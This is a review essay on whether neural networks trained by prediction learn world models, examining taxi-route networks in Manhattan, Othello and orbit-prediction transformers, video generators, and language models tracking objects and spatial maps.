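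This account shows a gap in the 2024 noise control, which Vafa and colleagues read as ruling out a correct map, though it ruled out only misprints. The control mislabelled random moves, and after each mislabelled move the route continued from the right place. A network that places the taxi at the wrong intersection may instead make a move that fits a distant corner, and the drawing algorithm then has to add a nonexistent street to fit the move. The number of errors probably doesn't explain the difference in results, since the control corrupted about 20% of routes, while Beckmann and colleagues found illegal moves in only 8.5%.

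Many of the network's confusions are harmless. It tends to represent intersections with the same legal moves by similar directions, which Beckmann and colleagues call affordance packing. If the network confuses two corners that both allow only north and east, its next move will still be legal, and its record of earlier positions can then correct the mistake. Vafa and others were more critical of this kind of grouping in later work on inductive bias. The grouping also confirms the warning in the Connect-4 example, because a network can make a legal move even when it has the wrong state.

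### How much of the critique this answers

Vafa and colleagues took low compression scores to mean that a network fails to recognise when two routes have reached the same place. This interpretation is wrong for the random-walk network, at least at the moment the routes meet. Beckmann and colleagues checked 146 pairs of routes. In every pair, including the 94 that failed the compression test, they could read the correct shared intersection from the network after either route.

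The failures came later, during the continuations. To show this, Beckmann and colleagues kept 60 pairs of 12-move routes fixed and changed only the destination.

| Moves to the destination | 1–4 | 5–11 | 12–20 | 21–30 | 31–45 | 46–60 | 61–99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compression | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Illegal moves per 1,000 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.27 | 1.18 | 4.45 | 9.18 |

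The length of the continuations can't explain the whole drop, because it hardly changes across the last three columns (83 to 86 moves) while compression falls from 0.70 to 0.17. Distant destinations seem to make the rides harder, as the weak-signal explanation predicts.

If a weak position signal were the whole problem, strengthening it should solve it. After every move, Beckmann and colleagues added the direction for the taxi's true intersection, which is like giving the network a satellite fix. The share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, so about two-thirds of the bad rides disappeared. Compression rose only from 0.524 to 0.691, about a third of the way to a perfect score. Success with detours rose from 63.1% to 71.9%, about a quarter of the way. (The starting figure is higher than the 51% in the 2024 table, which came from a smaller sample.)

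These figures don't support the claim that a faithful map plus a localisation problem accounts for everything Vafa and colleagues found. But a flawed map isn't the only possible reason the repair was partial. The edit acts at one layer and leaves the noise in place, and some detour rides fail because the taxi stops in the wrong place, which is not an error about streets.

The original failure may also have come partly from stopping training early. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained smaller networks on the same random walks for six passes instead of one, because performance had not levelled off after one pass. An ordinary next-token network scored 0.65 on compression and completed 85% of rides with random detours at three-quarters of the moves, compared with 0.50 and 74% for the 2024 network. A second network, which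 also learned to predict its own next activations, scored 0.71 and 95%, and the few errors left in its reconstructed map were mostly local.

Beckmann and colleagues ran the 2024 test code on Teoh's ordinary network and got a compression score of 0.523, almost the same as the large network's 0.524. Yet Teoh's smaller network put the taxi at the wrong intersection about a third as often (0.56% of steps against 1.52%) and made fewer illegal moves. If compression mainly measured these localisation errors, the smaller network should have scored clearly higher. Compression closely follows the illegal-move rate within one network, but it seems to depend on something else as well when networks are compared, perhaps on how the route so far affects probabilities near the 1% threshold.

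Vafa and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply, but they could fairly say that their definition concerns which continuations a network will generate, not its activations. By that definition, the random-walk network still hasn't recovered the map of Manhattan, because its predictions can depend on the taxi's route even when it represents the current intersection correctly. An ideal automaton's predictions would not depend on the route. The same network does well by the weaker criteria of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, which do concern activations. *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) suggests a way to combine the two approaches by applying compression and distinction to neurons, measuring whether inputs that lead to the same state activate the same neurons.

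The 2026 work refutes the inference that if a network's outputs imply a tangled map, the network has no map inside. Vafa and colleagues' practical warning still holds, because a network that loses track of the taxi on long rides is unreliable whatever it has stored. Beckmann and colleagues suggest training on long rides that are still far from their destinations. If the map is as good as they say, the network should need relatively little of this training, because it would only have to learn to keep using the map it already has.

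### The networks trained on shortest routes

The case for a hidden map is much weaker for the other two networks. Beckmann and colleagues ran the same measurements on them.

| | Shortest routes | Noisy shortest routes | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections read correctly on at least 90% of visits | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |
| Intersections where moving the taxi worked in most cases | 14.9% | 16.9% | 94.0% |
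| Next intersection read by the street probes | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% |
| Intersections with the full set of legal moves | 18.1% | 22.3% | 99.4% |
| Error when steering the goal compass | 25.8° | 23.2° | 18.1° |
| Success with detours | 0.0% | 0.2% | 63.1% |

These networks have a sense of direction but show little sign of a usable street map. A sense of direction and knowledge of common routes may be enough to reproduce shortest paths, which would explain why the networks fail so quickly once a detour puts the taxi somewhere unusual. The evidence supports Vafa and colleagues' conclusion much better for these networks than for the one whose map they chose to illustrate it.

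The first row is not directly comparable with the 2024 probe results, although the two seem to contradict each other. The 2024 probes read the position correctly 91% and 92% of the time in these same two networks, measured as the share of moments during rides at which a trained probe identifies the right intersection. The 2026 figure is the share of intersections that pass a 90% threshold, using averages instead of a trained probe. A method that was right 54% of the time at every intersection would score 54% on the first measure and zero on the second. Averaging over moments also gives more weight to busy intersections.

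The results also depend on the method. On the shortest-route network, Beckmann and colleagues' own trained probe was right 92.3% of the time, close to the 2024 result, while using the averages gave the right answer only 53.9% of the time. A trained probe can use small differences that the averages miss. So these networks contain a good deal of information about position, and the 12.7% figure does not measure how much of Manhattan they represent.

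It is less clear whether the networks use that information. Beckmann and colleagues used the probe's directions to change the taxi's position inside the shortest-route network, which then made the right move for the new position in 20.5% of cases, compared with 2.5% without an edit. Directions based on averages read the position less accurately but raised the rate further, to 35.5%. Neither set of directions worked reliably.

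### From "world model" to "world modeling"

Beckmann and colleagues propose studying a network's "world modeling" instead of asking whether it has a world model. They use the term for the separate abilities that let a network represent an environment and act on it: storing places and the connections between them, tracking the current position, identifying legal moves, and choosing one that leads to the goal.

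They tracked these abilities while training another small random-walk network and found that they developed at different times. After 1,500 training steps, the network had the complete set of legal moves for 87% of intersections and a compass accurate to about 25°. But the researchers could reliably read only 9% of intersections, and only 3% of its long test rides had no illegal moves. By 10,000 steps, they could read 71% of intersections, and about half the rides had no illegal moves. By the end of training, they could read 99.6% of intersections, and 95% of rides had no illegal moves. At step 1,500, a yes-or-no answer to whether the network had a world model would have hidden which of these abilities it had.

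The proposal fits the evidence from Manhattan, and it is more specific than a scale from maps to simulators because it measures each ability separately. But it could make the claim that a network has a map too hard to refute, since a defender can always blame a failure on some other ability. Beckmann and colleagues mostly avoid this problem by identifying which signal had failed, repairing it and counting how many errors went away. The repairs removed most of the illegal moves on long rides, but most of the errors in compression and detours remained. Until someone explains the remaining errors, part of the map could still be missing.

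## Whether predicting orbits amounts to learning physics

Beckmann and colleagues examined the taxi network without training it further. A year earlier, Keyon Vafa, who led the original taxi study, and three colleagues, including Peter Chang, had studied what a network draws on when it has to learn something new. Their main example was planetary motion. In the early 1600s Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which is enough to predict where they will be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that also accounts for tides and falling apples. Vafa's group trained a transformer on simulated orbits until it predicted them almost perfectly. When they trained it to output the force on each planet, the forces it produced followed no recognisable law of gravity.

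### A test of how a network learns

A small dataset usually fits many different rules, and a learner's inductive bias is its tendency to settle on one kind of rule over others. Vafa's group reasoned that a network with a world model should settle on rules about the state of the world. Their inductive bias probe tests this in five steps:

1. Postulate a state, such as the contents of every square in Othello.
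2. Give each state a random label, 0 or 1, and build a dataset of 100 inputs labelled according to their states.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the network on this dataset. Fine-tuning continues the training on a new task, which changes the network's weights.
4. Have the copy label inputs that were not in the dataset.
5. Do this 100 times with fresh random labels, and compare the copies' answers for pairs of inputs.

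The simplest domain in the study is a row of positions, called a lattice. A walker starts at position 1 and can move left, move right or stay. The inputs "right" and "right, right, left" both take the walker to position 2, while "right, right" and "right, stay, right" both take it to position 3. The table shows answers from four fine-tuned copies of the model, invented for illustration.

| Labels in the dataset | Right | Right, right, left | Right, right | Right, stay, right |
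|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position 2 is 0, position 3 is 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Position 2 is 0, position 3 is 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Position 2 is 1, position 3 is 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Position 2 is 1, position 3 is 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Two pairs of inputs end at the same position, and four pairs end at different positions. Across four copies, the answers agree in six of eight comparisons for the first group and 12 of 16 for the second, a rate of 0.75 in both.

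A copy that always went by position would agree with itself on every same-position pair. It would also agree on half of the different-position pairs, because random labels coincide half the time. Rescaling the results so that this ideal copy gets 1 on both gives

*respecting state = 2 × 0.75 − 1 = 0.5*

*distinguishing state = 2 × (1 − 0.75) = 0.5*

Either score alone is easy to maximize. A copy that always answers 0 gets 1 for respecting state and 0 for distinguishing it, and a copy that answers 0 or 1 at random gets the opposite scores. Only high scores on both measures suggest that a network sorts inputs by state.

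### Lattices and Othello

Vafa's group tested five kinds of network, and the table gives the two scores (respecting, then distinguishing) for three of them. LSTM is an older design that updates a fixed-size memory after each token, and Mamba-2 is a recent one that also works step by step.

| Network | Lattice with five positions | Othello |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.78, 0.92 | 0.56, 0.61 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.62, 0.86 | 0.65, 0.69 |
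| Transformer | 0.48, 0.68 | 0.70, 0.62 |
| Transformer, untrained | 0.27, 0.74 | 0.71, 0.84 |

All the trained networks predicted legal moves every time on the lattice and at least 99% of the time in Othello. The transformer still scored worst on the lattice, though the task only requires keeping count. In Othello, training on millions of games did not change its first score and lowered the second.

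Vafa's group think the networks sort boards by which moves are legal next. Two different Othello boards can allow the same moves, and training only on moves does little to make a network distinguish them. To check, they computed the distinguishing score separately for the two kinds of board pairs, and the transformer scored 0.63 when the legal moves differed and 0.46 when they were the same. They also fine-tuned a network to output the whole board and found that even when it got discs wrong, the legal moves on its board often matched those on the true board exactly. The taxi network grouped intersections in a similar way, but it could still tell most of them apart.

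A second set of results fits this conclusion less well. Vafa's group fine-tuned the networks to predict three facts about the board. The trained transformer correctly identified which colour had more discs 95.6% of the time, against 75.4% for an untrained one. The figures were 96.5% and 85.5% for whether Black had more discs in the top or bottom half, and 99.6% and 96.7% for whether Black had more along the edges. Learning to predict moves therefore helped a great deal with new questions about the board, although the bias scores show no benefit.

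The researchers report that networks with better bias scores also did better on these three tasks, with correlations between 0.46 and 0.97, but they give the correlations without their signs. Three of the accuracy correlations, recalculated from the published tables, have the same sizes but are negative, so networks with better combined scores did worse. This is largely because of one untrained network. It guessed almost at random, which gave it 0.99 for distinguishing state, and the formula for the combined score divides by one minus that number. The correlations therefore don't support using the probe to measure how well a network's knowledge transfers.

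The scores also depend on the amount of fine-tuning. In Othello, the transformer scored 0.86 and 0.36 with 10 examples per dataset, and 0.58 and 0.85 with 500.

### Ten million solar systems

For the orbit experiment, Vafa's group simulated stars with one to ten planets each. They turned positions into tokens by rounding every coordinate to one of 7,000 values, and trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million sequences. Its predictions of the next position had an R² above 0.9999. Even 100 steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousand times smaller than the error from assuming the planet hadn't moved.

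Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its star as

*F = G m₁m₂ / r²*

where *m₁* and *m₂* are their masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. The state, on Newton's account, consists of the masses and the relative positions and velocities. Vafa's group ran a version of their probe in which the labels were weighted sums of these quantities. The fine-tuned copies often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

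They then tested force directly by fine-tuning the network on the eight planets of our solar system, with the true force given at 1% of the time points. The forces it predicted for the remaining points were badly wrong in both size and direction. A simple method that looked up the two most similar states did well with the same labels, so the labels were sufficient for a learner that had access to the state.

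In the best-known part of the study, they fine-tuned the network on the strength of the force in about 9,000 systems and used symbolic regression to describe its answers. Symbolic regression is a program that searches for a short formula to fit a set of numbers. Applied to five random samples of the network's answers, it returned five different formulas, including

*F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))* and *F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁)*

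Three of the five leave out distance altogether. The look-up method's answers gave Newton's law every time.

One fine-tuned network produced all five sets of answers, so it was computing a single function. Vafa's group conclude that the network behaves as if it built a different law for each sample, but this takes the different formulas too literally. They more likely vary because no short formula fitted the function well. The network still failed to learn Newton's law.

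The comparison was also somewhat unfair to the network. The look-up method received the masses, while the network had to infer them, which is hard because a planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit around a much heavier star. Vafa's group partly allowed for this by revealing the force at two time points in each test system. They also trained a second network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, each of which noticeably moves the other. The second network gave *F ∝ m₁/eʳ*, which is simpler but also wrong. Masses can't explain the inaccurate arrows for our solar system, because the researchers had scaled the forces on each planet so that the largest was 1.

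The researchers ran a smaller test on three general-purpose models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and the strength of the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the rest. The prompt did not identify these values as forces. Most of the answers were poor, and the formulas fitted to them were wrong. All three models could have stated Newton's law if asked, but they failed to recognise that it applied here. The test covered five solar systems, and all three models are now well behind the best available.

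### Three missing assumptions

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) examined why the network had failed and whether they could fix it. They attribute the failure to the lack of three assumptions about the physical world that aren't built into an ordinary transformer.

The first is smoothness. The tokens for neighbouring coordinates, say 1.00 and 1.01, start with unrelated random vectors, so the network has to learn from data that the coordinates are close. Liu and colleagues trained a linear probe on the original network's token vectors and got an R² of only 0.86. When they plotted a circular orbit using those vectors, it appeared as four fuzzy clouds.

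They measured how this depends on the number of bins *V* and the number of training tokens *D*, using simple one-dimensional waves:

*1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × D^−1.15 × V^1.33*

Doubling the number of bins multiplies the error by about 2.5, and making up for it takes about 2.2 times as much data. Using 7,000 bins therefore meant that the model needed much more data to keep the error down. Liu and colleagues call the poor map a deal breaker, since calculating a force requires knowing the distance. But they probed the vectors before any layer had processed them, and a network that predicts positions almost perfectly must be recovering much of the geometry in its layers.

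Giving the network the coordinates as plain numbers avoids the problem but makes its predictions unstable. When the network feeds its own predictions back in, small errors build up until the planet falls into the sun or flies off. Liu and colleagues fixed this by adding random noise to the input positions during training, which taught the network to correct for small errors in them. With the right amount of noise, it beat the token version at every dataset size they tried.

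This improved network still represented forces only roughly. The assumption it lacked was locality in time, which follows from the way Newton's law works step by step. If *r* is now a planet's position and Δ*t* is a short interval, then

*next r ≈ 2 × current r − previous r + acceleration × Δt²*

Suppose a planet moves in a circle of radius 1 around a star at the origin whose gravity has strength 1, and its position is recorded at time steps of 0.2. One step ago it was at (0.980, −0.199), and now it is at (1, 0). Without gravity, it would move in a straight line to (1.020, 0.199). Gravity accelerates it by 1 towards the star, which shifts it by 0.2² = 0.04, to (0.980, 0.199). This calculation uses only the last two positions, and its result matches the correct point on the circle to three decimal places.

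Liu and colleagues therefore limited how many recent positions the network could use. Linear probes recovered the force from its activations with an R² of about 0.999 when it could use two positions and about 0.9 when it could use 100. For the dimensions and orientation of the ellipse, R² rose from about 0.9 with two positions to 0.998 with 100. Between two and 100 positions, the representation shifted from force to ellipse. Networks that could use more positions also predicted better, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise.

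These results are striking for such a small change, but they have limits. Liu and colleagues chose a length of two because they already knew the form of Newton's law, so the network had some help in finding it. The force in the equation above is also a weighted sum of three positions, two that the network receives and one that it has to output. If the network's activations keep all three, a linear probe could recover the force even if no part of the network uses it. The 100-position network's weaker score suggests that a probe can't always do this, but only an intervention could show whether a network uses the force, and Liu and colleagues made none. They also didn't run the inductive bias probe, which started the argument, on their improved networks, so nobody knows whether a network that represents force accurately would pass it.

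### Whether Kepler's answer is a wrong answer

In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, a blog post about the study, Liu goes further and objects to the question itself, arguing that world models aren't unique. People can catch a ball by extending its curve, without any knowledge of forces, and it would be odd to conclude that they have no model of how balls move. On this view, the transformer has a different world model from the one Vafa's group tested for.

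The way Vafa's group made their data supports this argument. They ignored the planets' pull on each other and produced each orbit by solving Kepler's equation, so every trajectory was an exact ellipse apart from rounding. Kepler's description is complete for such data, and a network can learn to predict the trajectories without learning any other. Freeborn counts a pattern as real if a finite description compresses the data and predicts new cases better than chance, and an ellipse clearly meets both conditions.

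The two descriptions also carry much the same information. If *a* is half the length of the ellipse, *M* the mass of the star and *v* the planet's speed, then

*v² = GM(2/r − 1/a)*

Someone who knows the ellipse and the star's mass can therefore work out the speed at any distance, or work back from the speed to the ellipse. But the relation between them isn't a weighted sum. Vafa's group scored the network on weighted sums of Newton's quantities, so a network organised around ellipses could score badly even if its activations contained all the necessary information. The group acknowledges that its method can only test for a world model specified in advance.

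Liu's objection has two weaknesses. The evidence for ellipses comes from Liu's networks, which received plain coordinates, and may not apply to the original network, which had a blurred map. Liu also partly concedes the point by making the comparison with Kepler. Vafa's group wanted to know whether learning to predict would give a network something useful for other problems in mechanics, and ellipses don't help much with those. Liu accepts this and suggests training on more varied motion. For example, three bodies of similar mass can move chaotically, along paths that no ellipse describes.

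A network that used a fixed ellipse would at least keep a planet's energy constant, because the energy depends only on the masses and *a*. Accurate predictors don't always keep energy constant. In *Prediction Is Not Physics*, Bukowski, Kothari and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators, on projectiles, pendulums and springs. Its paths were close to the true ones, but their energy varied 7,500 to 36,000 times as much as in the true motion. The ratio is so large partly because the true energy hardly varies, but checking only the errors in position would still have missed the problem.

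Researchers can also train networks on physical quantities directly. *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (2026) describes two-body networks trained to output energy, angular momentum and force in addition to predicting the next token. Such networks may be useful, but because of this extra training they can't show that prediction alone leads a network to learn physics.

### What a network knows and how it relearns

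Fine-tuning a network to test what it has learned also changes the network. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that the orbit network had learned something about force and that fine-tuning erased it. They repeated the experiment and compared several ways of extracting the force from the network, using 50 test sets unlike the training data.

| Method | Correlation with the true force | Average error |
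|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw positions | 0.45 | 65% |
| Linear probe on the unchanged network | 0.91 | 25% |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 | 45% |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 | 82% |

For Jupiter, the fully fine-tuned network's force pointed roughly the wrong way, with a correlation of about −0.9. Internò and colleagues traced the damage to the later layers. The neurons that changed most during fine-tuning became less closely related to a planet's speed and its distance from the star, but still tracked mass. They think the network could drop quantities it had needed before because the fine-tuning data was narrow, with every star having the same mass.

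This is good evidence that a network can fail the force test while its activations contain a fair approximation to the force. It doesn't fully explain the original result. The nonsensical formulas came from the larger dataset, where Vafa's group had varied the mass of the star, so narrow data of that kind can't be their cause. Internò and colleagues also chose which layer to probe by its score on the same 50 test sets, which slightly inflates the score, and they didn't compare the results for the orbit task with a probe on an untrained network.

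Their claim to have recovered Newton's law is weaker still. The best formula fitted to the probe's output was 0.1/*r*² plus a term that depends on the distance and the star's mass. In Newton's law both masses multiply 1/*r*², but in this formula neither does. The two simpler candidates they list had no 1/*r*² term. On the real solar system, the probe's correlation fell to about 0.4 for Venus, and its average error for Uranus was about 70%.

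Fine-tuning can also make a network seem to have learned more from its original training than it did. In the same study, a network trained on simulated supernovae predicted them badly, and a linear probe on it missed the energy by 140% on average. After full fine-tuning, the error was 18%. The network had evidently learned about energy during fine-tuning, so a good score would have been as misleading as the bad one for orbits.

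Fine-tuning damages some networks much more than others. *EEG Foundation Models Need Channel Adaptation, but Fixed Channel Mappings Often Suffice* (2026), a study of networks trained on recordings of brain activity, found that fine-tuning did worse than a probe on the unchanged network in 28 of 109 conditions. One network lost accuracy in 19 of 24 conditions, while another gained accuracy in 19 of 25.

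An experiment on arithmetic shows more directly that a network can master one task without learning a related one any faster. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports on small networks that had all learned to add, but with differently organised circuits. The researchers then trained them on subtraction. A network whose circuit was concentrated in fewer neurons needed 652 passes through the data. One whose circuit was spread over many neurons needed about 1,500, no fewer than an untrained network. By the logic of the inductive bias probe, the second network would seem to have learned nothing useful about arithmetic, though it added as well as the first.

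Vafa's group could accept all this. They say their probe tests how a model learns, and they chose it to avoid the problems of reading fixed activations. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa describes it as a test bed. If a model does well where the true world model is known, he says, scientists can have more confidence in it where the truth is unknown. For that purpose it matters little whether the network lacked the physics or lost it in fine-tuning, because scientists who adapt a network to a new problem will usually fine-tune it. The results are good evidence that this network's knowledge of orbits didn't carry over to forces under ordinary fine-tuning, but much weaker evidence that the network lacked the physics beforehand.

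Probes find forces or ellipses in the orbit networks, but whether the networks use them remains untested. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Internò and colleagues edited those quantities to see whether the predicted path changed. Researchers have gone further with simpler motion. A research highlight from IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics, describes transformers trained on oscillators, such as a weight on a spring. The researchers applied two tests of correlation and two of cause, and concluded that the networks compute the matrix exponential, a standard method for moving such a system forward in time. A similar test could show whether an orbit network relies on Kepler's ellipses or works out each step from Newton's force. Editing the length of the ellipse should shift every later position in the first case and do little in the second.

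### The same question about video

The same question arises for programs that generate video, where a viewer can see whether a dropped ball falls. In 2024 Bingyi Kang and colleagues trained video generators on simulated moving and colliding shapes, and found that the generators predicted motion well within the range of the training data but failed outside it. *WorldModelBench* (2025) scores commercial-style generators on five rules, including that objects don't pass through each other or float. *Can World Simulators Reason?* (2025) takes a favourable view, citing Google's Veo 3, which can show a basketball bouncing downstairs with plausible gravity and momentum. But a plausible clip is weak evidence that a generator has learned a physical law. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* points out that an apple may fall in a video only because the prompt described it falling.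 A harder test is to change the strength of gravity. *NewtPhys* (2026) did this with networks that analyse images, using small decoders trained on videos with Earth's gravity to read its direction and strength from the networks. When the researchers varied gravity from a tenth of its normal strength to about twice, the decoders still got its direction right but badly misjudged its strength. The decoders had been trained on only one strength, so the fault may lie with them rather than with the networks.

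## Whether findings from small models carry over to large language models

Most of the strongest evidence on both sides comes from purpose-trained models, such as the networks that learned orbits, taxi rides and Othello games, which were not trained on ordinary text. This is because a researcher who knows the exact rules can check every square and every street. The dispute, though, is mostly about systems like ChatGPT, and researchers often move quickly between the two kinds of model. Zhong and colleagues, for example, begin by asking whether large language models develop meaningful world models, and cite the taxi results as grounds for doubt. They then run their own experiments on the same taxi rides and on six-layer networks that navigate graphs of 100 points.

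### The case for extrapolating and the case against

Some conclusions carry over easily. One small network that represents a game board internally is enough to refute the claim that next-token prediction can never produce a model of the world. Claims about what large language models usually learn require more evidence.

The main reason to extrapolate from small models to large language models is that their networks are similar. Vafa and colleagues built their taxi networks on the design of GPT-2 and trained them to predict the next token. The larger ones have 1.5 billion weights, three times as many as one of the language models discussed below, so "small" can be misleading. It is also hard to see why a language model that reads about a city only in passing would learn a usable map of it, when 1.7 billion tokens of flawless directions around one city did not give a taxi network one.

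But a language model is also trained on street lists, guidebooks and explanations of how grids work, whereas the taxi network was trained only on turns. It also has to predict text on thousands of subjects, each of which gets a small share of its capacity. That might lead it to learn methods that work across many subjects, or only a shallow set of patterns for each one. Experiments on a single domain can't show which of these happens.

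The kind of training data matters too. In both Othello and Manhattan, Vafa and colleagues found that networks trained on random or artificial sequences recovered more structure than those trained on purposeful ones. People write for a purpose, so ordinary text is probably more like championship games than random play, and Othello-GPT's nearly perfect board may be unusually favourable. Karvonen's chess networks are more encouraging, because they learned an accurate board from human games when trained on enough games.

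### Tracking beakers and locked doors

Testing models trained on ordinary text avoids much of this guesswork. In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) tested BART and T5, two transformers that read a whole passage before writing a continuation. This is the study of coloured liquids and text adventures that Andreas later described in a lecture.

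Each beaker passage begins with the contents of every beaker and continues with instructions to pour, mix or drain. The researchers further trained the models to write the next instruction, but never to report what the beakers held. They then tested whether a linear probe could read the final contents. The table gives the percentage of cases the probe got entirely right, using T5 for the first two rows and the best available network for the next two.

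| | One beaker | All beakers | One game object | Whole game scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text, then beakers or games | 75.5 | 14.3 | 96.9 | 53.8 |
| Ordinary text only | 74.1 | 4.3 | 94.3 | 38.9 |
| Beakers or games only | 62.8 | 1.5 | 81.2 | 14.4 |
| No training | 64.9 | 0.4 | 74.5 | 11.3 |
| Assuming that nothing changes | 62.7 | 0.0 | 74.1 | 9.7 |

The second and third rows matter most here. Training on ordinary text alone gave nearly all of the accuracy on single beakers, while training on the beaker passages alone did no better than assuming that nothing had changed. That failure isn't surprising, since there were only 3,657 passages, compared with 20 million games for Othello-GPT. But whatever the probe found in T5 came mainly from training on text about other things. The results in the last column are weaker. Even the best model represented a whole scene correctly only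 about half the time, in games most people would find very simple.

Li, Nye and Andreas also edited T5's representations. They took one passage that ends with the first beaker empty and another that ends with the second empty, then replaced the representation of the second beaker in the first passage with the one from the other passage. The resulting combination, which no text had produced, should represent both beakers as empty. Of the instructions T5 then wrote, 75.4% were possible with two empty beakers, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the unedited passages. For BART, the figure was 57.7%, compared with 20.4% and 16.1%. Both models evidently used the representation, though much less reliably than Othello-GPT used its board. The passages in this test were also artificial.

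The models stored each beaker's final contents at the words that had described its initial contents. BART and T5 can do this because every position can take in information from later ones. A model that reads only from left to right, as most chatbots do, has to store the information somewhere else. Andreas thinks the models may store little more about each object than the latest text about it and what that text implies. This would be enough to represent a drained beaker as empty, but it is unclear whether it would be enough for a long story with many interacting objects.

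### Following a long series of changes

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, studied how language models keep track of changes. They gave models up to 100 shuffles of three or five objects and trained them to output the order after each shuffle. Shuffling is a useful test because many other tracking problems, including following any finite automaton such as the Manhattan one, can be mathematically translated into shuffles of five objects.

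Many of the models seemed to combine the shuffles in groups rather than work through them one at a time. The first layer combined neighbouring pairs, the next combined the results into groups of four, and the next into groups of eight. Seven layers are enough for 100 shuffles this way, because 2⁷ is 128. The method works because two shuffles in a row are equivalent to a single shuffle. Several Othello moves can't be combined so simply, because which discs turn over depends on what was already on the board.

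Other models first computed whether the number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half the possible orders, and then found the correct order among the rest by a similar process of combination. These models usually did worse on long sequences. Both types were accurate up to about the longest length they had trained on, and then got rapidly worse.

Changing only the order of the training data could change which method a model learned. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two methods. Pythia models that had already trained on text usually learned the first, while those starting from random weights usually learned the second. If two nearly identical networks can solve the same problem differently, the mechanism found in a purpose-trained network is a poor guide to a chatbot's, even if both represent the same facts. Li, Guo and Andreas leave open whether models use either method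 for situations described in ordinary language. Even if one problem can be translated into another, a network may not solve it that way.

### Space in words

Gurnee and Tegmark used probes to find representations of places and dates in Llama-2, but other researchers have studied spatial language more directly. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick found that larger language models could connect words such as "north" to positions in a grid and apply them to new layouts. Vafa and colleagues cite that study, and cite work by Mostafa Abdou and colleagues on colour as evidence that models recover the structure of what their training text describes.

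The steering experiment in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* shows how hard it can be to interpret an edit to a language model's activations. A 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 read descriptions such as "The cup is above the table", and the researchers added a direction to its activations before asking where the object was. The answer changed as intended in every trial for "above", "below" and "left", but in 79% of trials for "right", 62% for "in front" and 5% for "behind". Since the researchers scored the model on whether it named the relation, the edit might have made the word "above" more likely without changing any internal model of the scene. A follow-up question about a third object would have helped to distinguish these possibilities.

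The geometry is also less regular than it appears. If positions combine by addition, the direction for "above" plus the direction for "right" should match the direction for "diagonally above and to the right". For combinations like this one, the two directions differed by 6° on average within a few dimensions that the researchers had selected, but by 67° in the full activations.

Xia, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?*, trained a version of Qwen2.5 with half a billion weights on descriptions of a map that could not have been in its earlier training data. The map had 1,024 invented places scattered over a 100 km square, and each sentence gave the distance and compass bearing between two of them. The model trained on 80% of the pairs, and its distances for the rest were off by 0.11% on average. A nonlinear probe located places outside the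 probe's own training set with an average error of 1.2 km, compared with 39 km before the model was trained on the sentences.

These sentences give the distance and bearing from one place to another, which makes them far more informative than most writing about places. 1,023 well-chosen ones would be enough to draw the entire map. Xia and colleagues then trained the model on routes and asked it for routes between 200 places that had appeared only in the distance sentences. It never found the exact shortest path, but its routes ended about 10 km from the destination, compared with 50 km for a model that had trained on routes without learning the map first. So the model could use some of what it had learned from one kind of sentence for a different task. Its navigation was still fragile when the researchers forced it off its route.

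### A map learned from the prompt

In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) put the new map in the prompt instead. They assigned unrelated words to the squares of a grid and gave the model only the sequence of words from a random walk between neighbouring squares. This grid is an invented example.

| | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| apple | river | chair | cloud |
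| lamp | stone | glove | piano |
| bread | wheel | tiger | candle |
| moon | spoon | field | ticket |

A walk might begin "apple lamp stone wheel tiger glove". Earlier researchers had found that after a long enough walk, a model's activations for the words come to resemble the grid. Lepori and colleagues confirmed this in four openly available models with 4 to 27 billion weights. One of their measures is the share of the total squared distance between words that comes from neighbours:

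*share = Σ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² over neighbouring words / Σ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² over all pairs*

where *hᵢ* is the average activation vector for word *i*. A four-by-four grid has 24 pairs of neighbours among 120 pairs of words. If all the words were equally far apart, the share would be 24/120, or 0.2. If their vectors formed a perfect grid, it would be about 0.04. The models' shares generally fell as the walk got longer.

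The researchers then asked the models to use the grid. They gave a few examples of a rule, such as "apple → bread" and "river → wheel", and asked which word goes with "cloud". The rule here is to go two squares down, so the answer should be "candle". The walk never goes from "cloud" to "candle" in one step, so the models can't find the answer by copying a pair of adjacent words.

On the four-by-four grid, the models got about 40% of these questions right. They did about equally well when the rule was to go one square down, but on that version a model could score 33% by naming any word that had followed the given one during the walk. Some models got over 75% right when the prompt stated every word's coordinates, so the rule itself was not the main difficulty. The activations for the words also matched the grid less closely in the examples than during the walk.

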